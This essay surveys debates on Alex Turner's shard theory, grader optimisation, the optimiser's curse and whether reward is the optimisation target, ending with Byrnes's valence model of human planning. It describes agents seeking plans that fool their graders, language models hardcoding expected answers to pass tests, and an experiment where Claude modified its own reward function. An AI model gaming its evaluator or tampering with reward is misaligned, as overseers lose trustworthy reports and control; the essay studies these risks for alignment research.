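He was about 95% confident that no one would train a grader that is secure against actors of its own level, and about 90% confident that no one would do so even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, not based on calculation or experiment. One of his reasons was that simple goals don't seem to make the job easier. He couldn't think of a safe grader for petting dogs or moving a strawberry, any more than for human values as a whole, which suggested to him that the design was the problem rather than the goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem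 into two extremely hard problems*, he later described robust grading as unnecessary and unnatural as well as extremely hard.

"Unnatural" refers partly to what alignment researchers call the non-adversarial principle, the principle that designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to contain it, because at best they are wasting computing power. A passage that Turner quotes compares this to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. In the actor–grader design, the actor puts its effort into fooling the grader, which has to put effort into not being fooled.

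Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of both essays, at first defended a stronger version of this, arguing that a grader optimiser works against its own interests and would give up the arrangement if it thought about it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and the most persistent critic of the second essay, pointed out that this assumes the agent has some other standard by which its grader could be wrong. AIXI, for example, gets its reward from outside and would not do better by its own standards if it stopped pursuing that reward. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much. The remaining objection is to the whole system of people and machine, and Shah thought it applied equally to an agent with values of its own. Its designers would be struggling to make those values match theirs while it searched for plans that did well by its values and badly by theirs.

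### Two plans for diamonds

Suppose the grader is a geologist who reads each plan and estimates how many diamonds it would produce. Plan X is to dig at a known deposit. It would yield 10 diamonds, and she rates it 10. Plan Y comes with survey data arranged so that she believes there is a rich deposit where there is none. It would yield nothing, but she rates it 1,000.

One agent wants diamonds, and the other wants a high rating from the geologist. Both predict her ratings correctly. The table shows what each agent does, depending on whether it can tell from its world model that the survey data is misleading.

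| Agent | Sees through plan Y | Doesn't see through plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wants diamonds | Expects 10 from X and none from Y. Chooses X and gets 10. | Expects 10 from X and 1,000 from Y. Chooses Y and gets none. |
| Wants a high rating | Expects ratings of 10 and 1,000. Chooses Y and gets no diamonds. | Expects ratings of 10 and 1,000. Chooses Y and gets no diamonds. |

When the agents understand plan Y, they respond to it differently because they want different things. The agent that wants a high rating still favours Y, even though it knows that there are no diamonds at the site. If it gets smarter while the geologist stays the same, it will find more plans like Y, whereas the agent that wants diamonds will get better at rejecting them.

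When neither agent understands plan Y, both carry it out. This case is central to the dispute because it means that wanting the right thing doesn't protect an agent from its own mistakes. A reader called tailcalled gave Turner an example in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that surgery would make him more hardworking, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen, and claimed only that value-child isn't looking for such errors on purpose.

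That difference can affect the agents' choices even before they know whether the survey data are misleading. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, and could find out by drilling a test hole. If the agent that wants diamonds doesn't drill, it will choose Y and expect 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 diamonds. If it drills first, it can fall back on X if the site is barren, so it expects 703, three more than without the test. The agent that wants a high rating gains nothing from drilling, since the geologist has already given Y a rating of 1,000. If she would see the results, it has a reason not to drill, because she might lower her rating.

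This helps only an agent that already has some doubt about Y. It is also less reassuring if the agent considers many plans, since more of them will fool its own world model. Wei Dai, who had defended argmax against Turner's first essay, observed that people keep arriving at crazy ideologies while sincerely looking for answers. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner accepted that people fall for bad ideas, but expected a reflective agent to avoid lines of thought in which it was likely to fool itself.

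### Two things to get right, or one

Foster compared the designs by asking what an agent's choices depend on. He used CoinRun, a video game in which a trained agent might have learned to head for a coin or for the right-hand edge of the level. If the coin is always at the edge, both goals lead to the same behaviour. Once someone moves the coin, the agent's behaviour depends on which goal it learned.

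According to Foster, designers who want diamonds from a grader optimiser must both find a diamond grader that the actor can't exploit and get the actor to base its choices on that grader's ratings. With a values-executing agent, they only have to get the actor to base its choices on how many diamonds it expects.

Foster answered the objection that "diamond" is a hard concept to put into an AI by arguing that "the grader" is a concept too, and that neither has to be impossible to fool. A swindler could pass off cubic zirconia as diamond to an agent that wants diamonds, or show a faked video of an approving grader to an agent that wants approval. Being fooled in these ways would be a failure of skill, which an agent with the intended motive would work to avoid. Even if "diamond" were the harder concept, he thought the extra difficulty would be far smaller than the difficulty of building an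 unexploitable grader.

Shah accepted the logic but not the conclusion. He thought both requirements stem from the difficulty of evaluating an AI's plans accurately. Suppose that, during training, the AI holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera, and the trainer mistakes them for real diamonds and rewards it. The trainer has then begun to build an agent that wants pictures of diamonds. To instil the right value, the trainer must be able to recognise such tricks, and a trainer who can do that already has a good grader. Solving Foster's single problem therefore also solves the other one.

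*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, gives some support to each of them. It discusses helper systems, AI components that help train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it has an incentive to find an exploit, and less likely if it is being optimised for something largely independent of the helper's output. That fits Turner's emphasis on motive. But the incentive can arise simply because the helper directly provides the training signal, so training can exploit a grader even if no one intends the finished agent to want high ratings from it.

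Turner objected that values don't have to be perfect. An AI with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection, whereas a grader that greatly overrates a single plan can cause a disaster. But Shah hadn't asked for perfection in either case. A grader need only be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. And the wrong values he feared were very different from the right ones. For example, a trainer who wants diamonds might reward an AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", because that thought led to diamonds at the time, and the AI might later cover the universe in quartz.

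Shah called his own argument loose. Its weak point, he said, is that instilling a value might take only an 80% solution to the evaluation problem, while a grader optimiser might need one that is more than 99% complete.

### The rating of a plan and the value of its outcome

Many graders, like Anna's table, first predict the outcomes of a plan and then score them, so the rating G(p) is the plan's expected utility. Foster stressed the difference between wanting a high G(p) and wanting the real outcome, o, to have a high utility, U(o). The geologist predicts 1,000 diamonds from plan Y and scores one point for each, so G(Y) is 1,000. The real outcome has no diamonds, so its utility is zero. An agent that wants a high U will use its own better predictions to correct hers, while one that wants a high G will welcome her mistake and study how she predicts outcomes to find more mistakes.

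Foster concluded that an agent that cares about the U of real outcomes isn't a grader optimiser, even if it also thinks in terms of a grader. This considerably narrows the range of agents that Turner's objection to grader optimisation applies to. Someone who maximises expected utility in the usual sense wants good outcomes and treats the calculation as the best available forecast of them. The objection doesn't apply to that person, although the optimiser's curse still does.

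An agent that cares about real outcomes can still have flaws in how it scores plans. Shah imagined an AI that values diamonds, runs fleets of factories, and finds that it could save energy by allowing some impurities. Even a 0.001% improvement is enormous at that scale, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Shah asked how this differed from searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond. Foster replied that all of the agent's thinking, including its thinking about that concept, would be aimed at making diamonds. He said it might look for savings that raise no such doubt, or commit to a purity threshold before changing the process. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would tolerate about as much impurity as there was in the diamonds it first learned from.

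### Shah's challenge

Shah then asked for a story of a grader optimiser failing that he couldn't match with a similar failure by a values-executing agent. The story had to end in a bad outcome, not just in an agent that "cares" about the wrong thing. As an example of such a match, he said that if a grader optimiser alters its brain to feel as if it had lots of diamonds, a values-executing agent could do the same, because its training had rewarded it whenever it saw diamonds and had left it valuing the sight of them.

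Foster had already argued that the key difference is that a grader optimiser wants to manipulate its grader even when everything goes according to plan. Shah replied that if everything goes according to plan, the agent can't manipulate its grader, and that if the designers fall far enough short of that plan, both kinds of agent cause harm. The grader optimiser manipulates its grader, and the values-executing agent fights people for resources to spend on its inhuman values.

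He also thought that Turner was picturing a weak grader, one that sees only the finished plan. A plan might be to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond. Few graders could judge that from the text, but the agent that wrote it probably knows what the sequence is for. Shah's grader would see all the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps the AI's entire training history. It would reject plans that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match. Shah wanted to use a grader like this to oversee training, and wasn't proposing that anyone set out to build a grader optimiser. He thought the result would be acceptable even if the trained agent turned out to want high ratings from the grader.

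Foster pointed out that at least one plan that would make such a grader harder to fool must be rated above *every* plan that fools it. A high rating isn't enough, because if the geologist gives 900 to a plan to improve her judgement, plan Y still wins with 1,000. Shah agreed, but didn't think this favoured either side.

By the end, their views were close. Foster thought the deeper problem was to understand the reasons behind an AI's decisions, and that people who could do this would no longer need to predict every consequence of its plans. Shah counted that as accurate evaluation. Foster added that even with this understanding, a grader optimiser would remain an agent under restraint, with no wish of its own for the restraint to hold. He would rather use the same understanding to give the AI the right values. Shah answered that people don't know exactly what they want an AI to want, and may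 prefer one that follows a process they like, such as helping them to do better philosophy. He thought values-executing agents were a poor fit for this, and if forced to choose, he would take the grader optimiser. Foster still found values-executing agents more promising, but agreed this wasn't obvious.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano accused Turner's first essay of conflating two kinds of grader: one in the outside world, such as a person, who is vulnerable to the agent's actions, and one in the agent's head, which only ranks imagined plans. The agent can still find plans that the inner grader misjudges, but Christiano saw no reason why such plans should be especially common in open-ended tasks or involve dangerous actions.

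Turner replied that he had meant only the grader that sorts plans, and he edited the essay to make this clearer. He did think open-ended tasks were worse, because they allow more plans and more kinds of event. A position in the video game *Dota 2* that upsets a human judge into writing down an absurd number must be far harder to arrange than a real situation that does the same, since the real situation can play on the judge's insecurities and memories. He explains why errors would be easier to find in open-ended tasks, but does less to show that the resulting plans would be dangerous, since a plan that fools a grader can simply be useless. Evaluation-child at his blackboard, for example, is harmless. The danger comes from particular plans, such as the one that builds a second superintelligence.

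Christiano also made the practical objection that telling designers not to search for high-scoring plans would not help unless planning turned out to be unimportant or everyone agreed to give it up. People may well build AI systems that generate several plans and pick the best, or the systems may learn to do this in training, because it works. There are reasons to think that powerful systems of this kind would tend to disempower humanity, and no one has a safe substitute. The only approach he considered remotely close to working was to run much the same search with a utility function that doesn't reward disempowering people.

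Turner said he didn't want to do away with planning, and he didn't claim to have made search safe. He expected a value-child with bad values to kill people. Some readers doubted that a planner could avoid having a grader. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher interested in neuroscience, thought that human brains choose plans more or less by grading them.

### How long the grading has to hold up

Shah's challenge has at least a partial answer. Suppose the geologist grades every training plan correctly, because she understands them all, and her employers give the agent exactly the motive they intended. Later the agent becomes smarter than she is and thinks of plan Y. It will carry out Y if it wants high ratings from her, but if it wants diamonds, it will see that Y produces none and choose X.

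The grader optimiser fails without any further assumptions, but Shah has to add one to make the second agent fail in a matching way. One possibility is that training left the agent wanting the wrong thing despite correct grades. For example, if every transparent rock it met had been a diamond, it might have learned to want transparent rocks. Another is that becoming smarter changed what it wanted. Shah considered this a serious risk, and remarked that several people would probably destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. Both assumptions are plausible.

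The two kinds of agent therefore still differ in how good the grading must be, and for how long. A grader optimiser needs a grader that holds up against every plan it will ever devise, even after it has outgrown the grader. An agent with its own values needs grading that is good enough to produce the right values while they are forming. Turner's 95% and 90% figures concern the first, harder standard, so they are not evidence that training can meet the second.

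## An agent whose values are learned influences on its thinking

Value-child, the boy who cares about working hard rather than about his mother's ratings, needs a mind that works differently from evaluation-child's. Turner's account of that mind comes from shard theory, which he had developed with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) took humans as their main evidence in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July of that year, because people are the only general intelligences known to develop human values.

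### How reward builds a shard

A shard is a learned influence that pushes decisions towards some kind of outcome in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains how one might form. Someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the joke-teller's reward centre, which triggers credit assignment, the process that picks out the thoughts that led to the reward. Those thoughts, such as deciding to see the friend and tell the joke, become stronger and spread to similar situations. After enough events like this, the person has a lasting shard that pushes towards friendship in certain contexts.

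At first such an influence may be little more than a reflex. Once the person has a world model and can plan, the influence can set goals for the planner and favour some plans over others. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. When a child's juice shard is active, it bids for plans that, according to the child's world model, lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't.

One simple way to write this down borrows from neural networks. Each active shard adds a push, positive or negative, to each thought or action that might come next. If T(a, c) is the total push towards option a in context c, the chance of a is:

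P(a | c) = exp T(a, c) / Σ(b) exp T(b, c)

where the sum runs over every available option b. Suppose a schoolboy could think next about either maths or a video game. His hard-working shard pushes towards maths with a strength of 2. His game shard pushes towards the game with a strength of 1 in an empty corridor and 3 when his friends are discussing it. The chance that he thinks about maths is then 73% in the corridor and 27% among his friends, although he has the same shards in both places.

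The theory is less precise than this formula. One reader of the original essay asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons can move between shards. Another complained that most of the essay's true claims had already appeared under other names, mainly in work on predictive processing (the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs) and on minds made of several agents.

### Why "maximise my candy value" is a type error

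Turner's third essay of late 2022, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, takes a liking for candy as its example. It describes a candy shard as a collection of if–then rules, including these three:

1. If candy appears in the centre of the visual field, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50, blood sugar is below 6 and the plan under consideration puts candy within reach, tell the planner to make getting candy a subgoal.
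3. If someone mentions candy and hunger is above 20, salivate.

Turner imagines a few thousand rules of this kind, built up by tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime. A person would still value candy if they lost the third rule, or if its threshold fell from 20 to 14. But if "flower" replaced "candy" in every rule, they would eat flowers when hungry. Turner concludes that a value can survive a lot of damage as long as its main concepts stay roughly intact and it is active often enough.

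A grader for brute-force search has to be right about every possible plan, whereas a shard only has to work in the situations that the agent gets into. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse. Charles Foster pointed out that dependence on context also has a drawback, because an influence trained in one context may fail to activate in another where the designers need it.

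This is why Turner calls "maximise my candy value" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. Argmax needs something that gives each plan a number. A shard takes in a situation and changes what the agent is likely to think or do next, so it may not rank its own outputs. The situation in which the shard is most active would not be one with lots of candy, because the second rule applies only when hunger is high and blood sugar is low, and eating candy turns it off. The rule would stay on in a starving person who is always about to reach some candy.

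Turner admits that the complaint is a bit pedantic. People often say "maximise my values" when they mean doing as much good as possible by their own standards, and he doesn't object to that.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't in general produce reward optimisers, even if reward builds an agent's values. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers, for example, reward without pizza to pizza without reward.

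He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes REINFORCE and PPO. The simplest of them updates the agent like this:

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | c)

Here θ is the set of numbers that make up the agent's neural network, and π(a | c) is the probability that it takes action a in context c. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | c), is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. R is the reward, and α is the step size. A positive reward makes the agent more likely to do the same thing in similar contexts. The reward scales the change to θ, and the network doesn't need to represent the reward.

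Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably thinking about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens that thinking. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward and considers pressing it. It predicts that doing so would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish lying around, which is a bad outcome by its current values, so it rejects the plan. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading, or stimulating their own reward systems directly, for the same reason.

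One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, training favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward all at once. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce creatures that care mainly about it.

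A robot might also bump into the button early in training. Turner agreed that this would make the robot more likely to press the button again, and advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. So his conclusion depends on how training goes, as well as on the update rule.

Turner made an exception for AIXI, which pursues reward by definition. Critics dispute how many practical systems are also exceptions. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Another critic said that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which excludes both people and language models. That claim is too strong for language models, since developers have often trained them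 with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner later added a note that limits the essay to model-free versions of these methods, in which the agent learns to act without planning with a world model. He expected the conclusion to hold for some planners too, depending on how much of their thinking consists of search at the moment of decision.

### Value-child's morning

Turner wrote a speculative account of value-child's first day at school with his new values. His mother has given him one shard for working hard and another for behaving well, and has left the rest of his mind alone. The story reads almost like an algorithm:

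1. Value-child meets his friends, who start talking about the video game *Fortnite*. His world model predicts that he will still be thinking about it in Mr Buck's maths class.
2. His planning machinery comes up with an example of what the hard-working shard favours, which is paying rapt attention in that class. The prediction clashes with it.
3. The clash sets off a habit he has learned, which is to query his world model about why it predicts so much distraction.
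4. The world model returns several causes, one of which is that he is standing near his friends. Their talk activates his game shard. Thoughts about the game are rewarding, so they lead to more of the same.
5. The world model also turns up an old prediction that he will pay just enough attention to stay out of trouble. This dates from before he had his new values, so he works it out again. He will now try to concentrate, but he will still daydream.
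6. The new shards bid against staying with his friends. His planner sets a subgoal of removing the cause of the distraction, and the first concrete version it finds is to get away from them.
7. He asks a boy called Steven about a maths problem and starts to walk off.

Value-child is aware of very little of this. He notices that he is uncomfortable and looking for an excuse to leave. With the strengths assumed earlier, moving to an empty corridor would raise his chance of thinking about maths from 27% to 73%.

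He never lists plans or adds up a total score. He finds one candidate plan by tracing the cause of a problem, and he acts on it as soon as he has it. This search takes little effort, but he may miss better plans, such as asking his friends to talk about something else. The story describes a planner that neither searches all plans nor wants a high rating, but it is not evidence that any real mind works this way.

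### Five changes at a time

Turner also sketched a planner of this kind in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It uses a world model and a function called diamondShard, which rates predicted consequences by how many diamonds they contain. The intended procedure is:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing, predict its consequences and rate them.
2. Ask the world model for five possible changes to the current plan.
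3. Go through them in order, predicting and rating the consequences of each changed plan.
4. Adopt the first one that beats the current plan, then return to step 2.
5. If none of the five is better, carry out the current plan.

The code as printed wouldn't do this. It creates the changed plan but predicts the consequences of the old one instead of the new one, so it compares the old plan with itself and never finds an improvement. After adopting a change, it also continues through the same batch of five, although according to its own comment it should use new ones. Turner presented the code as a brief attempt that leaves a lot out.

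Suppose the current plan should produce 10 diamonds, and the five changes would lead to 8, 12, 40, 9 and 15. The planner adopts the second change without ever finding out that the third would lead to 40, then asks for five changes to the new plan.

If each changed plan were an independent random draw, this planner would rate about ten plans on average before a whole batch of five failed. If one plan in a million were badly overrated, its chance of meeting one would be about 1 in 100,000. But real changes build on each other, so the process could run for much longer. It could also reach a badly overrated plan through a series of small changes that each look like a modest improvement.

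A plan can include starting a different kind of search, such as research into better ways of synthesising diamonds, so the planner can choose where to search next.

### Is this still a planner with a grader?

The pseudocode surprised Rohin Shah, because it looked to him like a standard planner. It has a loop that looks for better plans and an evaluator that rates them, so he would have expected Turner to call it a grader optimiser. Turner answered that it merely uses a grader. He would get a grader optimiser by replacing diamondShard with a function that rates each plan by the score a diamond grader would give it. Like the agent that wanted a high rating from the geologist, the new planner would favour plans that trick the grader, whereas the original would reject them.

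Shah pointed out that this replacement leaves the rest of the planner unchanged, so both versions search equally hard for plans that their evaluator rates highly. Safety depends on the world model detecting a trick in one case and on the diamond grader detecting it in the other. Turner replied that he had left out another difference, in the part that suggests plans. A vegan activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, since each has spent years learning about what matters to them. An agent that had learned to seek high grades would often think of studying the grader, whereas one that had learned to seek diamonds rarely would.

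Shah accepted this but didn't see how it changed the conclusion. He thought that if the difference comes from what training has rewarded, the argument should be about how training goes, whereas Turner's had mostly been about motives. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader optimiser. He suggested that their real disagreement was about how hard it would be to train each kind of agent, but Shah wasn't convinced. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* leaves the exchange unresolved.

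Shah is right about the structure. In the pseudocode, diamondShard returns a number that the planner tries to raise, so the type error has disappeared. This planner differs from the brute-force one in how it searches. A learned model generates its candidates by suggesting changes to the current plan, and the planner may rate only a handful of them and can choose where to search. As another reader observed, these are differences of degree, and a designer could combine them in many ways.

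### Thinking about what to think about

Turner's reply to the optimiser's curse relies on that last ability. A reflective agent predicts the effects of its own thinking, so it can assess a line of thought as it would any other plan. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could either improve its synthesis methods or explore plans in which it simulates hostile superintelligences. A simulated superintelligence might trick it into believing that a worthless plan would make many diamonds. The agent predicts that exploring those plans would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on synthesis. According to Turner, reflective agents with almost any values would avoid adversarial inputs for the same reason.

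In the earlier example, one plan in a million has an error of +100. Suppose a reflective agent can't tell such a plan from a truly excellent one. If it knows how common these plans are, it can limit itself to 10,000 candidates and expect a true value of about 2.7. If it wrongly believes that all its errors are small, it will search as widely as it can and end up with about 1.5, as the brute-force planner did.

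Reflection therefore requires something like the accurate prior that the statistical correction required. It requires a little less, because an agent can decide not to search too widely without knowing how to recognise the plans that would fool it.

Turner imagined Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asking whether an agent that gets smarter will consider more options and so bring the curse back. He answered that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it. This answer also depends on the agent seeing the danger in advance.

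Vivek Hebbar, who had discussed the essay with Turner, proposed a more formal version. The agent is loyal to an idealised utility function, U, but can only estimate it with an evaluator, Eval. If the agent uses Eval to rate the plan "run argmax over many plans using Eval", it can work out that this search would probably find plans that score high on Eval and low on U. The agent therefore gives the search a low rating and doesn't run it. By the same reasoning, the agent would replace Eval with a second evaluator that it expected to be closer to U.

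Turner liked this reasoning but didn't think people have anything like U. In his view, a person consists only of shards, not of crude rules with a sophisticated utility function behind them. But in Hebbar's version, U gives the agent a standard by which Eval can be wrong. An agent that values diamonds has a partial substitute for U, since a stone either is a diamond or isn't. A substitute is harder to find for a value such as loyalty. If someone gives up an old friendship because of a clever argument, they may have been fooled or they may have changed their mind, and on Turner's account only their other shards can determine which.

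Even the diamond case is less clear than it looks. In a 2023 discussion of these essays, two readers argued about "Liemonds", an imaginary, easily made material that an agent's concept of diamond includes by mistake. One expected the agent to fill the universe with Liemonds and be content. The other replied that training had rewarded thoughts about how to make diamonds but never thoughts about loopholes in the concept, so the agent had no particular reason to look for any. That is a good reason to think the agent wouldn't look for Liemonds. But if it happened to discover an easy way to make them, reflection wouldn't stop it, because it wouldn't expect to lose anything by making them.

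In tailcalled's neurosurgery case, the mistake is in value-child's world model. He has thought about the operation and predicts that it will make him more hardworking. If he asks whether it is wise to consider the plan, he will consult the same faulty model and find nothing wrong.

Turner described a case in which the deception comes from inside the agent. A shard for luxury goods proposes buying a golden laptop and, to win over the altruism shard, stresses that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. In humans, this is usually called motivated reasoning. It is an exception to Turner's principle that values steer an agent's optimisation without being optimised against. He expected such deception to stop once the agent was smart enough for its shards to bargain with each other. Until then, any reward that follows the purchase will strengthen the habit of arguing this way.

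The sincere people Wei Dai describes, who arrive at crazy ideologies, pose a further problem because nobody need be deceiving them. They follow arguments that seem good to them at each step. An agent could protect itself by avoiding unfamiliar ideas, but it would miss discoveries, and a dangerous idea can look just like a useful one to the agent considering it. Turner's argument is a reason for such an agent to be careful, but the agent can't use it to work out which ideas to be careful about.

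### The diamond proposal

Turner wrote *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, one of the essays in the series by Pope and colleagues, to show how someone might train a values-executing agent. In the core proposal, as his later summaries describe it, the trainers take a pretrained model and reward it for collecting diamonds, so that it forms an influential diamond shard early on. As the model becomes reflective, it protects this value because it predicts that a future self that cared less about diamonds would make fewer of them.

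In a short critique, the real Soares argued that rewarding an AI for collecting diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it generally intelligent, the trainers would have to add tasks that require thought, and rewards for those tasks would give it other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the diamond value to split into a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

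Turner's argument about candy is a partial answer to this, since a value can be somewhat off and still have much the same effect. But the argument applies only to changes that leave the main concept roughly intact. An agent that wants to be near diamonds has a different concept, and one stone could satisfy it.

Soares's most serious objection was that an agent's values can change when it reflects on them. He observed that most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of them. Reflection can also let a weaker value win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but after some thought the unease may prevail. Likewise, a diamond shard could be strong during training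 but lose when the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Soares thought Turner had shown only that the agent would become aware of its shards.

Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds will resist changes that lead to fewer diamonds. This answer works if the agent foresees the change and the diamond shard has enough influence to block it. Soares worried about the process that determines how much influence each shard ends up with. Turner took a similar danger seriously, telling one reader that he expected sudden shifts in the relative strength of an AI's shards and wanted to understand which disturbances would cause them.

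Soares also thought the proposal addressed the wrong problem. His colleagues had posed the diamond problem to learn how to point a mind reliably at a simple target, even in an idealised setting with unlimited computing power. An AI that made a decent amount of diamond while spending much of its resources on other things would be progress, but not a solution. Turner objected to the idealisation because it allowed for an unreflective agent that searches every plan. If real agents escape the curse by thinking about what to think about, that assumption rules out the solution.

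### What language models changed

By 2025 Turner had given up one of his arguments about reward. He had assumed that an agent would learn to pursue things like rubbish or diamonds long before it knew what reward was, so reward-seeking would come too late to become its main goal. He had been picturing a robot and a trainer with a button. But a language model has already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about getting reward from the start, and training can strengthen them.

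He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. Besides learning the concept, models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they think of themselves as smart AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition what a trained system wants, and that "reward hacking" by language models does not refute this. Typically, a model that reward hacks passes a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task in an unintended way. It is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to lead Claude by gradual steps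 to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result concerns tampering, but a model could also want reward and pursue it by ordinary means. Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet test for this reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want the reward, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying a way of talking from its training text.

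He has predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He would accept that he was wrong if someone published a credible demonstration of a system that, when it must choose between getting reward and finishing the task, chooses reward more than 70% of the time across a range of tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and its trainers must not have instructed it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

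## The human brain as a planner

Shard theory draws its main evidence from people, but the same evidence can support a different picture of planning. Steven Byrnes, who told Turner that human brains choose plans more or less by grading them, has a model of the brain in which a single signal rates every thought. He agrees with Turner and Pope that reward shapes what people come to want, but in his model everything a person has learned to want affects decisions through that one rating.

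### How a thought becomes an action

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes uses "valence" for a brain signal that determines whether a thought stays. For example, if the thought "I could open the window right now" has positive valence, it stays, and may lead to an action or to more thoughts along the same lines. If its valence is negative, the brain discards it and searches, partly at random, for another thought. Elsewhere, Byrnes describes valence as the feeling that something is a good idea.

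The model has three main parts. A thought generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex, contains the world model and comes up with thoughts. Learned assessors guess how good each thought is. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem react to basic matters such as pain, suffocation and food when hungry, and their reactions are the reward that trains the assessors. Together they run a loop:

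1. The thought generator proposes a thought, based on what the person perceives, knows and was just thinking about.
2. The assessors guess its valence.
3. The innate circuits accept this guess unless they have better information, in which case they override it.
4. If the resulting valence is positive, the person keeps the thought and acts on it or develops it. If it is negative, the person drops the thought and the loop starts again.
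5. Whenever the innate circuits override a guess, the assessors learn from the difference.

Suppose a thirsty man has concluded that what he is doing is pointless, and then water touches his tongue. His brainstem gets taste signals directly, so it can override the low valence and correct the assessors for next time.

A child's idea of going to the candy store shows how the parts fit together. One simple rule for how her assessors learn is:

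new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5 and eating candy brings a reward of 8, the value of "eating candy" rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7 over her first three pieces. One wet afternoon, the thought "I'm going to the candy store" comes to her. The idea of eating candy is part of that thought and contributes 7. The idea of walking through the rain contributes −3. If a thought's valence is roughly the sum of its parts, the total is +4, and off she goes.

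The candy motivates her because the idea of it is active in her mind now. She hasn't added up future rewards or predicted how she will feel in the shop. Byrnes says that people sometimes make such predictions, but that the loop doesn't require them.

If she remembered that the road was flooded, the valence might turn negative and she would think of something else. Byrnes argues that decisions need both this comparison between one thought and the next and a process that generates several options at once and picks the most promising. Either way, she considers very few of the things she could do that afternoon.

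She may also rate the thought of a situation she would like to be in, without any plan for getting there. According to *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, if an imagined future has positive valence, the brain is liable to carry out plans that bring it about. Some behaviour bypasses the loop. For example, nobody learns when to vomit by trial and error, because humans have an evolved reflex for it.

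### What experiments show about human planning

Byrnes says the brain runs a version of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, so no one can program his model and compare its choices with a person's. But psychologists have tested how people generate, discard and learn to rate plans.

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied discarding in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Their participants learned a maze of six positions. From each position, two buttons led to two other positions, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. Participants then had to plan up to eight moves ahead, which allows up to 2⁸ = 256 sequences. A few moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group.

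A planner that rated every sequence would notice that losing 70 is worthwhile if it opens up a move that wins 140, but the participants often missed this. In the model that best explained their choices, they stopped thinking about a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, whatever came afterwards. They did this even when it cost them money, and a general dislike of losses didn't explain it.

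Byrnes's loop would produce this behaviour if the thought of a large loss had negative valence and nothing else about the sequence outweighed it. Any planner with a rule to abandon sequences at large losses would make the same choices, so the behaviour isn't specific to his model. It counts against the idea that people search all the plans open to them, even in a maze small enough to learn by heart.

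People also leave things out before they start to compare plans. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues had participants move through mazes on a grid of 11 by 11 squares, with blocks in the way. The researchers proposed that a person plans in a simplified maze, c, that contains only some of the blocks. The best simplification is the one that maximises:

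value of c = utility of the plan made using c − number of blocks in c

Suppose that someone planning a route through a maze would hit a dead end and take four extra steps if they ignored a particular block. Keeping the block in mind takes one unit of effort, which is less than the four steps it saves, so the simplified maze should include it. It should leave out a block in a far corner that doesn't affect the route. With seven blocks, there are 128 possible simplifications.

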